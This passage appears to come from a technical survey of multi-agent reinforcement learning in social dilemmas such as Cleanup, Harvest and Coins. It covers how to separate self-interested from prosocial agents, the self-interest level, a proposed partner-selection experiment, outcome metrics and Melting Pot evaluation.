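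Wang and colleagues point out that real agents rarely know each other's rewards perfectly. In Harvest and Cleanup, an agent could try to estimate them by counting the apples it sees others eat, but it sees only a small part of the map. If it counted unseen agents as earning nothing, it would receive a guilt penalty for eating alone in a corner, even if the others were eating just as much elsewhere. If it ignored unseen agents, it could avoid the penalty by staying out of sight.

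## Telling self-interested from prosocial behaviour

If two agents in Cleanup both clean the river, one may have a reward for helping the group, while the other cleans only because it will eat the apples later. An observer could see no difference between them. Three separate questions apply to each agent:

- **Reward:** what reward trained it?
- **Effect:** what does its behaviour do to the others' returns?
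- **Cost:** does it give up return of its own?

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used by Anastassacos and colleagues, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. An agent that cooperates has therefore either made a mistake or learned from a reward that includes something besides its own payoff.

Researchers also use the word "prosocial" in different senses. Some use it to describe the effect of agents' behaviour. Anastassacos and colleagues write that agents with a "purely selfish" objective produced a "prosocial society", and Leung and colleagues write of agents that learn to act pro-socially without built-in cooperative preferences. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, however, an agent is prosocial because of its reward, even if its behaviour leaves others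 worse off. The definitions at the start avoid this confusion by using "prosocial" only for the reward and "cooperative" only for the effect.

### Costs that later rounds repay

In a repeated game, cooperating can lower an agent's reward in one round but raise its total over the episode. In the model from *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, cooperating immediately lowers an agent's reward by c, and any gain comes later, through better partners.

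In the earlier example with b = 20, c = 1 and a variance of 0.16, an agent that cooperates in the first of two rounds loses 1 point and gains 3.2 in the second. If it also cooperates in the second round, it loses another point and gains nothing in return, because the episode then ends. It therefore gains 1.2 points overall by cooperating in both rounds, but would gain 2.2 by cooperating only in the first. The model's agents each have a single probability of cooperating, so they can't treat the last round differently, and this is the only reason they cooperate at a loss in it.

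The agents in Anastassacos et al. have a similar limitation. They observe past moves but not how many rounds remain, so a self-interested agent may cooperate in the final round simply because its observations don't show that the round is the last.

Russell and colleagues' agents mostly defected against strangers but cooperated in lasting pairs. After the first defection, nearly 70% either stayed whatever the partner had done or left only if it had cooperated. An agent that leaves a cooperator has just earned 5 points by exploiting it. By leaving, it avoids retaliation and may meet another cooperator that knows nothing of its past. Although every agent learned from its own payoffs throughout, an observer would think them ruthless after seeing only first meetings and might think them kind after seeing only lasting pairs.

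### Cleaning as a sacrifice or an investment

In a spatial game, no payoff table shows what cooperation costs. Suppose an agent in Cleanup gives up 1 apple now to clean the river, and the cleaner water brings it 1.2 extra apples 50 steps later. The value of those apples today depends on the agent's discount factor:

- At 0.99, they are worth 1.2 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.73, so cleaning is a sacrifice of 0.27.
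- At 0.999, they are worth 1.2 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 1.14, so cleaning is an investment that gains 0.14.

The break-even discount factor is about 0.996. The other agents get the same benefit either way, and the cleaner's movements may be identical too.

Whether cleaning is a sacrifice also depends on whether rewards are discounted. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that cleans anyway ends the episode with 0.2 more apples than if it had not, but its discounted return, which it was trained to maximise, is lower. A researcher who compares total scores would therefore see no sacrifice.

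Other agents can also change whether cleaning is a sacrifice, even if the cleaner itself stays the same. If a neighbour learns to reach the new apples faster and the cleaner's share drops from 1.2 to 0.9, cleaning is a sacrifice even at a discount factor of 0.999, where the share is worth 0.86. Hertz and colleagues suggest two forms of cooperation in Cleanup, which differ in how much the cleaner's return depends on others. An agent that looks after its own stretch of river gets much of the benefit of its own work, while agents that take turns have to trust each other, because each cleans before it knows whether the others will do their part.

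Purely self-interested agents also clean up pollution. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues trained seven agents, rewarding each only for its own apples. In one recorded run, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only after pollution had stopped new apples from growing. The more cooperative agents in the study typically started cleaning at a lower pollution level. Cleaning is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a prosocial reward, and the pollution level at which it starts cleaning is more informative.

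### Restraint, inability and apparent generosity

An agent that leaves the last apple in a Harvest patch may be saving it for the group or for itself. Under the 2018 rules, an apple returns to a bare square near one remaining apple with probability 0.005 per step. If an agent spares the last apple and eats everything that grows on one such square, it collects 5 apples on average over the next 1,000 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, those 5 apples have a present value of about 0.5, less than the 1 point for eating the last apple. At 0.999 their present value is 3.2, so an agent with the patch to itself has a selfish reason to wait. If five agents shared the new apples equally, each agent's share would be worth only 0.63, and sparing the last apple would again be a sacrifice.

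The agent may also have no interest in apples. One way to check is to show agents when the episode is about to end. An uneaten apple is then no use to anyone, so both a self-interested agent and one that values the group's total should eat it if they can. An agent that still walks past it was probably not showing restraint earlier.

Agents that don't clean may never have learned how. Willis and colleagues reduced this risk by first training an agent alone and capping pollution at 40%, so that any cleaning made some apples grow. They then used the trained policy as the starting point for larger groups. But in their seven-player version, pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at once, so a lone agent that stops cleaning may be prosocial but unable to make a difference.

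*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* (2025) found that agents developed internal representations of their partners' competence, which carried over to unfamiliar partners. This happened only when the agents could influence how tasks were divided. But a competent partner may still be unwilling to help. The difference between inability and unwillingness matters when agents choose partners, because losing partners may push an unwilling agent to cooperate but won't teach an incapable one to aim its cleaning beam. The incapable agent may be more useful with an easier task.

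Apparent generosity can also be the best selfish policy. In Externality Mushrooms, another game studied by Willis and colleagues, five agents choose between several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all five. An agent that eats green instead of red gets 0.4 instead of 1 and gives the others 1.6 in total, which looks like ordinary cooperation. But each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent earns 0.4 every time someone else eats a green one. If its choice leads the others to eat two more green mushrooms, it gains 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it gave up, ignoring discounting.

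Agents trained from scratch on their own rewards missed this, eating almost nothing but red mushrooms and earning less than they could have. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time did learn to eat green ones. Willis and colleagues believe these agents learned the long-term benefit from this schedule. Habit may also have played a part, because a green mushroom immediately gives a lone agent 2 points, twice as much as a red one. Even when researchers know an agent's reward exactly, they may not know why it behaves as it does.

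### Punishment and avoidance

Punishment can harm one agent and help many others. When a Tit-for-Tat player in the original partner-selection experiment defects against a known defector, it cuts the defector's payoff from 4 points to 1. If the defector learns to cooperate as a result, its future partners benefit. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the punisher as behaving cooperatively. That is reasonable for the population, but someone who measured only the effect on the current partner would conclude the opposite. The punisher also doesn't need to care about others, because defecting earns it one point more than cooperating would.

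An agent that avoids defectors protects itself, but not necessarily anyone else. In the opting-out game, an agent that leaves a defector sends it back into the pool, where it may be paired with another agent. An agent that stayed and defected in return would earn only 1 point per round, but would keep the defector away from the others.

Choosing cooperative partners isn't evidence that an agent is prosocial, because exploitative agents look for cooperators too. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* points out that agents may have reason both to appear cooperative, so that others pick them, and to exploit the cooperators they pick. In a matrix game where everyone sees every move, an agent can appear cooperative only by cooperating. In a spatial game such as Cleanup, it may need to clean the river only when others can see it.

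Being excluded hurts an agent, whatever the reason. In one simulation by Russell and colleagues, the cooperators had paired up by the end, and the defectors could exploit only each other. If a cooperator's record is wrong, the same process can isolate it, even though no agent meant to harm it.

### Where definitions of prosocial behaviour fail

A simple definition calls an agent prosocial if its training reward gives weight to others' rewards. One problem is that the same weights can represent either concern or payment. Willis and colleagues let agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards. If each of n agents keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, agent i's reward becomes

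R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. With seven agents and s = 0.25, an agent gets 0.25 points for an apple it eats and 0.125 for each apple that another agent eats.

After training with reward exchange, one agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples but received a share of the reward from those the others ate. Its cleaning is self-interested if the exchange is a contract, but prosocial if a designer built the same formula into the agent as an intrinsic reward. In both cases the agent would learn from the same rewards, and it might end up with the same policy.

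A prosocial reward also doesn't guarantee cooperative behaviour. Agents rewarded for equality, for example, can satisfy it through mutual defection.

If prosocial behaviour is defined by its effect, it can be identified without knowing an agent's reward, but behaviour that helps others by accident also counts. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone collected more apples than seven agents together, even when the seven shared a team reward. Willis and colleagues note that, with a shared reward, all seven would be better off if one followed the lone agent's policy and the other six stood idle in an empty corner. An agent that never learned to move would therefore leave the others with higher returns than one that overharvests.

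A third definition adds the cost. It compares what an agent earns with what it could have earned by acting selfishly:

cost = max V(π′, π₋ᵢ) − V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Here V is agent i's expected return, πᵢ is its policy, π₋ᵢ are the other agents' policies, and the maximum is over every policy π′ that agent i could use. Behaviour would count as prosocial if this quantity is positive, meaning that the agent gives up some of its own return, and the others benefit. The reference-policy and niceness scores described earlier do not measure what the agent gives up.

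Finding the maximum return on a large map is hard, so researchers would have to train a selfish agent and use its return as an estimate. If the best selfish policy earns 100 but training finds one that earns only 60, an agent that earns 70 appears to give up nothing when it actually gives up 30. The agents that ate red mushrooms show that training can miss a better selfish policy. The opposite error occurs when an agent lacks skill. An agent that is bad at finding apples in Harvest earns far less than it could and leaves more for others, so it meets both conditions without any prosocial motive.

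The payoff an agent gives up by cooperating also depends on how the others play. An agent that always cooperates gives up nothing if every possible partner plays Tit-for-Tat, since no other policy earns more. If every partner always cooperates, the agent earns 1 point less per game than it could by defecting. The same agent would therefore count as prosocial only in the second population.

Anastassacos and colleagues point out that the consequences of an action include what other agents learn from it, so even a perfect calculation against fixed partners is incomplete. Such learning is another aspect of the non-stationarity that Du and colleagues describe. Suppose an agent could earn 20 extra points by defecting throughout an episode, but its partners would then learn to retaliate. By cooperating, the agent gives up 20 points against its partners' current policies, but it may give up nothing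 once their learning is included.

### The self-interest level

Researchers can also measure how strongly a game discourages cooperation. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep under reward exchange while still preferring to cooperate. It ranges from 1/n, where the n agents must share all rewards equally, to 1, where they cooperate without any exchange.

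In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 3, cooperating is better under reward exchange if

3(1 − s) > s

so s must be below 0.75. Each player can therefore keep almost three quarters of its reward.

With more than two agents, cooperation has to be worthwhile no matter how many of the others cooperate. In the invented four-agent game from the discussion of Schelling diagrams, the hardest case is when all three others cooperate. An agent that joins them loses 6 points and raises each of the others' returns by 6. Under reward exchange, joining is worthwhile only if s is below 0.5.

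*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduced the measure for games with payoff tables, in one version where all agents exchange the same share of their rewards and a more general one that allows other patterns of transfer. It found that cooperation can be much harder to encourage in one dilemma than in another that looks similar, and that large groups sometimes have to share almost all their rewards. For example, suppose each of n players can put money into a fund that multiplies it by k and divides the result equally. Contributing is worthwhile if s, the share of rewards each player keeps, is below k/n. With k = 3, players can keep up to 75% in a group of four but only 10% in a group of thirty.

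Willis and colleagues extended the measure to Markov games, where they had to estimate it by training agents. They started with agents that had learned to maximise their own rewards, then lowered s in steps, training the agents for another 9,000 episodes (18 million moves) at each step. Their estimate of s* is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly worse than the best average total. The table shows averages over five runs.

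| Share kept (s) | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as an apple eaten by another agent at a share of 0.29, and twice as much at 0.25.

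The difference between the two games is less certain than the ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the lower total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counted as significant because Willis and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.1. With the common threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same range. Willis and colleagues also acknowledge that more runs or longer training might change the results slightly.

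How much sharing agents need also depends on their earlier training. Agents that had previously trained alone, instead of in a selfish group, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated s*, though more slowly. The estimate therefore shows how much sharing it takes to get a selfish group to cooperate, and agents with different earlier training may need less.

The self-interest level s* is a property of the game, so an s* of 0.29 doesn't mean that the agents playing it are 29% selfish. But it can help interpret their behaviour. If s* is close to 1, self-interested agents have reason to cooperate anyway, so their cooperation is little evidence of what their rewards are. If s* is low and agents trained only on their own rewards still cooperate, something else must explain it, such as partner selection.

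The value s* also does not directly measure how easily cooperation can arise. In the earlier Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so s must be below 2/3. This threshold is lower than the 0.75 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt without any sharing. This is because s* requires cooperation to be worthwhile even against a defector, whereas partner selection can help agents avoid defectors.

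### Tests that change the incentive

Since different rewards can produce the same behaviour, researchers can learn more by changing what an agent gains from it. The table shows what two kinds of agent should do once they have had time to adapt, assuming they learn well.

| Change to the game | Self-interested agent | Agent that values the group's total | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching replaces partner choice | Cooperates less if partner choice was its incentive | Keeps cooperating | Random matching may also break up lasting pairs |
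| A signal marks the last round | Defects in that round | Cooperates in that round | The agent may not have learned what the signal means |
| A fence keeps the cleaner away from the apples | Stops cleaning | Keeps cleaning if others can eat | Others may reward the cleaner in some other way |
| The game pays well for each cell of waste removed | Cleans if able | Cleans if able | This tests ability, not motive |
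| A visible countdown ends the episode | Eats any apple within reach | Eats any apple within reach | This tests interest in apples, not motive |

The fence is probably the most useful of these tests for Cleanup. In the cleaning example, it cuts the cleaner's return from 1.2 apples to zero, so cleaning is a sacrifice at any discount factor. But if other agents choose partners by their cleaning record, a fenced-off cleaner might still clean to attract them. The test would then also have to hide the record or remove partner choice.

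Researchers also have to decide whether the agent may keep learning during the test. A trained policy maps observations to actions, so an agent with a fixed policy may keep cleaning behind the fence out of habit, which doesn't show that it is prosocial. If the agent keeps learning and still cleans after many episodes, habit is a less likely explanation.

A test has to fit the prosocial reward it is meant to detect, because some prosocial agents would fail a test designed around the group's total. The deontological agents described earlier lose reward only for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, so nothing in their reward discourages defecting against a new partner if that partner has no record. They might therefore defect when they first meet a partner, as Russell and colleagues' self-interested agents do.

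Changing the number of players can also help distinguish self-interested from prosocial behaviour. When Willis and colleagues trained agents on their own rewards in Commons Harvest, groups of two to four maintained good harvests in all five runs, but groups of five to seven ate all the apples. They explain that an agent gets the whole benefit of each apple it takes but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone, so its share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. The small groups' restraint therefore depended on their incentives. Agents that valued the group's total reward should have kept some restraint in larger groups, unless the larger group made cooperation too hard to learn.

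### When a designer needs only the behaviour

A designer who wants a clean river may not care why the agents clean it. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to give every agent in a decentralised system a cooperative reward, so the environment should lead even selfish agents to behave in ways that don't seriously harm others and preferably benefit them. They conclude that researchers should look beyond reward design to how agents interact. Russell and colleagues similarly describe partner selection as a way for agents to find and maintain "pro-social connections". In both cases, the agents behave prosocially but their rewards remain selfish.

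Self-interested cooperation is enough as long as the incentives stay in place. A market that always lets traders see each other's records and choose whom to deal with may work well even if the traders have no concern for others. The designer can then test the behaviour under the conditions the agents will face.

Self-interested cooperation isn't enough if the conditions that sustain it may change. Agents that cooperate to keep their partners may stop when relationships end, records disappear or newcomers no longer retaliate. For example, a designer might test four self-interested agents in Commons Harvest, then put seven on the map and train them further. Their restraint could collapse even though their reward functions were the same.

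An agent known to have a prosocial reward still needs testing, because it may misjudge what helps others or choose partners that exploit it. Knowing the reward helps the designer decide which changes to test. For a self-interested cooperator, the most important changes are those that remove its future gain from cooperating. For an agent rewarded for the group's total, they include changes that prevent it from telling which actions helped, or that leave it with nothing after it helps.

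## Testing whether partner selection caused the cooperation

Agents that choose their partners may cooperate for several reasons. They may have chosen well, or they may have met the same partners often enough for retaliation to deter defection. They may also have an intrinsic reward for cooperating, or be on a map where self-interested agents would cooperate anyway. As with Leung and Turrini's experiment, a comparison with random matching isn't enough to separate these explanations.

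### A design with seven conditions

The hypothetical design below uses Coins, where players can take each other's coins. Twenty agents play in pairs, each pair on its own board. Before each 100-step game, every agent picks a partner from a menu, and the partner cannot refuse. An agent's record is the share of the coins it took in its last game that were its own colour. Each agent's return covers ten consecutive games with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward one game later keeps about 90% of its weight and agents have a reason to keep a good record.

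| Condition | How agents get partners | Record shown to the choosing network | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | At random before each game | None | Own |
| Matched contact | From a copied schedule | None | Own |
| Hidden records | By choice | None | Own |
| Shuffled records | By choice | Another agent's record | Own |
| Selection alone | By choice | The candidate's true record | Own |
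| Intrinsic reward alone | At random before each game | None | Partly shared |
| Both together | By choice | The candidate's true record | Partly shared |

The matched-contact condition copies the pairings from a selection run but gives each agent the schedule of a randomly chosen agent from that run. Some agents still play more games than others and some pairs still meet often, but an agent's behavior no longer affects whom it meets.

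Only the choosing network's information changes across the seven conditions. The playing network always receives the current partner's true record, so agents can retaliate in every condition. This separation matters because records can affect several decisions at once. Dasgupta and Musolesi varied which behaviour counted towards reputation in populations with direct punishment and partner selection. Final cooperation was highest when both playing and punishing counted, but they concluded that reputation did little beyond helping agents choose trustworthy partners. The harm from giving reputation to the network that decided on punishment seemed to outweigh the benefit of giving it to the playing network.

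The menu always lists candidates in the same order, so agents can learn from their own games to prefer a particular individual even when records are hidden. Agents shown shuffled records should cooperate about as much as agents shown none, provided they learn to ignore the records. If they cooperate more, the shuffled records may be helping only by making agents try more partners.

The intrinsic reward has to leave room for partner selection to increase the return. Guo and colleagues trained agents in Coins with different amounts of reward exchange. The average return was 39 when agents kept their whole reward, 93 when they kept 80%, and 162 when they kept two thirds, close to the 164 they reached by sharing equally. Partner selection could add almost nothing if agents kept only two thirds, so 80% is a better setting.

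An experiment where agents can only stay or leave needs different controls: pairs that always stay and pairs that always switch. Reversing Out-for-Tat would be a poor placebo because the reversed rule also favours cooperation in the model from *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*.

Researchers would also need a payoff table for their exact version of Coins. Guo and colleagues report that their version has fear but not greed, so an agent does best by cooperating with a cooperator, as in a Stag Hunt. That seems inconsistent with rules under which every coin earns a point, and in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version an agent gained 41 points by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. If greed is missing, the experiment can't show whether partner selection restrains exploitation.

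### How many runs

With 20 runs per condition, the number Son and colleagues used, the design takes 140 runs. The 20 agents within a run learn from each other, so they aren't independent observations. If the final cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07 around the average. Three runs, as in the benchmark experiments of *Melting Pot 2.0*, give ±0.37.

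Son and colleagues compared their settings by checking whether the confidence intervals overlapped, which can miss real differences. If two averages are 0.12 apart and each has an interval of ±0.07, the intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 0.12 ± 0.10, which excludes zero. The plots should also show every run, because an average can hide how the runs differ. If ten runs end in full cooperation and ten in full defection, the average is 0.5 even though no run ended near that value.

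### What each pattern of results would mean

| Pattern of cooperation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High with selection alone, low in the other four conditions without intrinsic reward | Choosing partners by their conduct caused the cooperation |
| As high with matched contact as with selection alone | Repeated contact was enough |
| As high with hidden records as with selection alone, but low with matched contact | Agents chose well from their own experience and didn't need the records |
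| High only with both together | Neither partner selection nor this intrinsic reward is enough alone |
| As high with intrinsic reward alone as with both together | Selection added nothing, unless cooperation was already near its maximum |
| Lower with both together than with intrinsic reward alone | The intrinsic reward may lead agents to choose partners that exploit them |
| Low everywhere | The agents may be unable to learn the game, which training on a fully shared reward would test |

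The design can also show whether partner selection and the intrinsic reward reinforce each other. Suppose the average return is 39 with random matching, 60 with selection alone, 93 with intrinsic reward alone and 140 with both. Selection then adds 21 points without the intrinsic reward and 47 with it.

A check that takes less compute is to shuffle the records after training, with learning switched off. If agents then choose worse partners, they were using the records. But testing whether cooperation would have developed without the records requires training a population with shuffled records from the start.

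### Measuring the group's outcome

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* defines four measures, each averaged over episodes. Rⁱ is agent i's total reward in an episode of T steps with N agents.

- Collective return: U = Σᵢ Rⁱ / T
- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ)
- Sustainability: S = Σᵢ tⁱ / N, where tⁱ is the average step at which agent i collects a reward
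- Peace: P = (NT − Z) / T, where Z adds up the steps that all agents spend out of the game after a beam hit

The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If four agents earn 10 each and a fifth earns nothing, equality is 0.8. If one of the five earns everything, equality is 0.2, the lowest possible value for five agents when no returns are negative.

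Negative returns, which are common in Coins, make the formula meaningless. For example, returns of 10 and −8 give −3.5. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* counts negative returns as zero, which gives 0.5 here, but the result is then the same however much the poorer agent lost.

Sustainability and peace are more useful measures in Harvest, where apples can run out and agents can remove each other. In the 2017 study that introduced the measures, self-interested agents learned to harvest so fast that they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Returns and sustainability later recovered while peace fell, because the agents had learned to hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Partner selection that keeps some agents out of the field could raise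 returns in the same way, without any agent learning restraint. Researchers should therefore also report how many agents were harvesting.

Returns should also be reported alongside measures of conduct. In the Clean Up experiments of Guo and colleagues, agents with a fully shared reward cleaned 110 river tiles and had a return of 970, while agents that exchanged a smaller part of their rewards cleaned 107 tiles but had a return of 1,780. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a social value orientation of 90° left 38 apples on the map, compared with 24 for agents with a fully shared reward. Leaving more apples looks more cooperative, but their return was only 255, compared with 420, probably because apples they left for others went uneaten.

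### Measuring the choices

The share of choices that go to cooperators is a poor measure of accuracy by itself. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, this share reached 90%, but if 90% of all agents had just cooperated, random choice would have done equally well. A corrected score is

L = (A − p) / (1 − p)

where A is the share of choices that go to cooperators and p is the share of cooperators among the candidates. If A is 0.9, L is 0.8 when half the candidates are cooperators and 0 when 90% are. To avoid having to decide who counts as a cooperator in a spatial game, researchers can compare the average record of the chosen agents with that of all candidates.

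The Gini coefficient also shows how unevenly choices fall, if nᵢ is the number of times others choose agent i:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |nᵢ − nⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ nᵢ)

Chance alone produces some inequality. If 20 agents each pick a partner at random, G is about 0.5 for a single round and 0.05 for 100 rounds combined. The baseline for G should therefore be random choice over the same number of rounds.

Uneven partner choices can be a normal stage of learning. In the experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents strongly favoured the few cooperators around episode 2,500, but chose more evenly as Tit-for-Tat spread. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, choices were highly concentrated in the low-cooperation runs, where agents saw identities but only one past move, and more even when agents saw longer histories. High concentration is therefore more worrying if it persists late in training.

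Partner selection also needs to make exclusion costly. Comparing popular agents with unpopular ones doesn't measure this, because they also behave differently. Instead, the program can bar others from choosing a given agent in a random half of the test games and compare its returns:

X = E[R | others may choose the agent] − E[R | nobody may choose it]

X can be close to zero even for a very popular agent. The favoured cooperators around episode 2,500 earned about as much as everyone else, because most of the agents that picked them defected. In Coins, X could be negative, since a partner that takes an agent's coins lowers the agent's return. X matters most for defectors, because if it is near zero, being shunned gives them no reason to change.

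### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with the partners they trained with may have learned only those partners' habits. According to Du and colleagues, an agent that cooperates with strangers must reciprocate with willing partners, resist exploitation by others and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. To learn this, it needs to encounter enough varied behaviour in training.

Melting Pot tests for this ability. Its protocol has three parts: the map and its rules, called the substrate; the focal agents under test; and background agents, or bots, that the focal agents have never met. Focal agents may train on the map without limit but never with the bots, and they don't learn during the test. A map combined with a set of bots is a scenario. The main score is the average return of the m focal agents,

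R̄ = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ

where the sum leaves out the bots. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber bots, so the test shows whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the bots' conventions. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one focal agent, which shows whether its behaviour still works if everyone adopts it.

The protocol needs some changes to test partner selection. Melting Pot fixes who takes part in an episode, so agents can choose partners only within maps such as the "in the matrix" arenas. In the Coins design, the menu could include bots that always cooperate, always defect, retaliate, or cooperate only until someone picks them. These bots would first have to play each other to build up records. The universalization test is less useful here because choosing between identical agents makes no difference.

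The original 2021 baselines show why performance in training is not enough. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* compared three learning algorithms on 21 maps. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except on purely competitive maps, a prosocial version trained on the group's average return. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, two of the prosocial versions scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also did worse overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones to score clearly better than random play. *Melting Pot 2.0* later expanded the suite to over 50 maps and 250 scenarios.

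### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023. Teams submitted agents for four maps, including Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma arena. The organisers tested the 23 finalists in 51 scenarios that the teams could not train on, although the teams had seen scores on 12 of them during a practice phase. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

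The winning team used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its agents could tell focal players from background players, and the team refined the rules by watching where the rules failed. The team did well on average, although its estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma arena was the lowest of the eight teams that the organisers analysed in detail.

High focal scores often came with poor returns for the bots. In one video, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory. Agents that favour their own group may exclude a cooperator as readily as a defector, but their behaviour would look like successful partner selection if a researcher measured only the focal score and cooperation within the pair. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that scoring should include several measures of welfare, and that ranking teams on each map separately would have stopped them from winning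 by doing well on only a few maps. A test of partner selection should also report the bots' returns and how often focal agents reject cooperative bots.

### Faster test suites

SocialJax, the 2025 suite by Guo and colleagues, makes large comparisons more practical by running many copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor. A billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in *Melting Pot 2.0* on the same hardware, depending on the training software. At these speeds, the 140 runs of the Coins design would take up to 17.5 days instead of at least 2.4 years.

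The actual time would probably be longer, because SocialJax by default trains one shared network for all agents. Partner selection works only if agents behave differently, so each agent needs its own network, which SocialJax supports but trains more slowly. The returns that Guo and colleagues report also come from agents that trained together, so researchers would still need to test generalization with unfamiliar bots.

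Speed was only one of the obstacles. In August 2026, Son and colleagues still listed sequential social dilemmas as future work for their research on partner selection.

### When an experiment fails

Exploration and learning rates can change the outcome of partner selection, so every condition needs the same amount of tuning. If researchers tune these settings only for the selection condition, the controls may do worse for that reason alone. A small sweep could compare selection alone with random matching at every combination of three exploration rates and three learning rates. With five runs per condition at each combination, the sweep would take 90 runs.

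| Sign of failure | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects early | This is normal at first. If it lasts, agents may explore too little, behave too much alike, or gain from a good record too late | Train for longer, measure the variance in cooperation, and add a few fixed cooperators to see whether agents learn to choose them |
| One agent is chosen by all | It may be the only cooperator, or the choosing networks may have learned its name or place on the menu | Swap its policy with another agent's while keeping both names and menu places, and see whether the choices follow the conduct |
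| Agents avoid everyone, in games that allow it | Playing alone may earn as much, agents may treat unknown partners as defectors, or finding a partner may take too long | Measure the return from playing alone, then assign agents to known cooperators and see whether they stay |
| Cooperation vanishes with new partners | Agents may have learned individual habits or names, or the newcomers may lack records | Test familiar partners under new names, give newcomers accurate records, and train with more varied partners |
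| Results reverse with exploration or learning rate | Random defections may break up good pairs, or a higher learning rate may split the population into cooperators and defectors | Repeat the main comparisons across the sweep, plot each run, and test trained agents with exploration and learning switched off |
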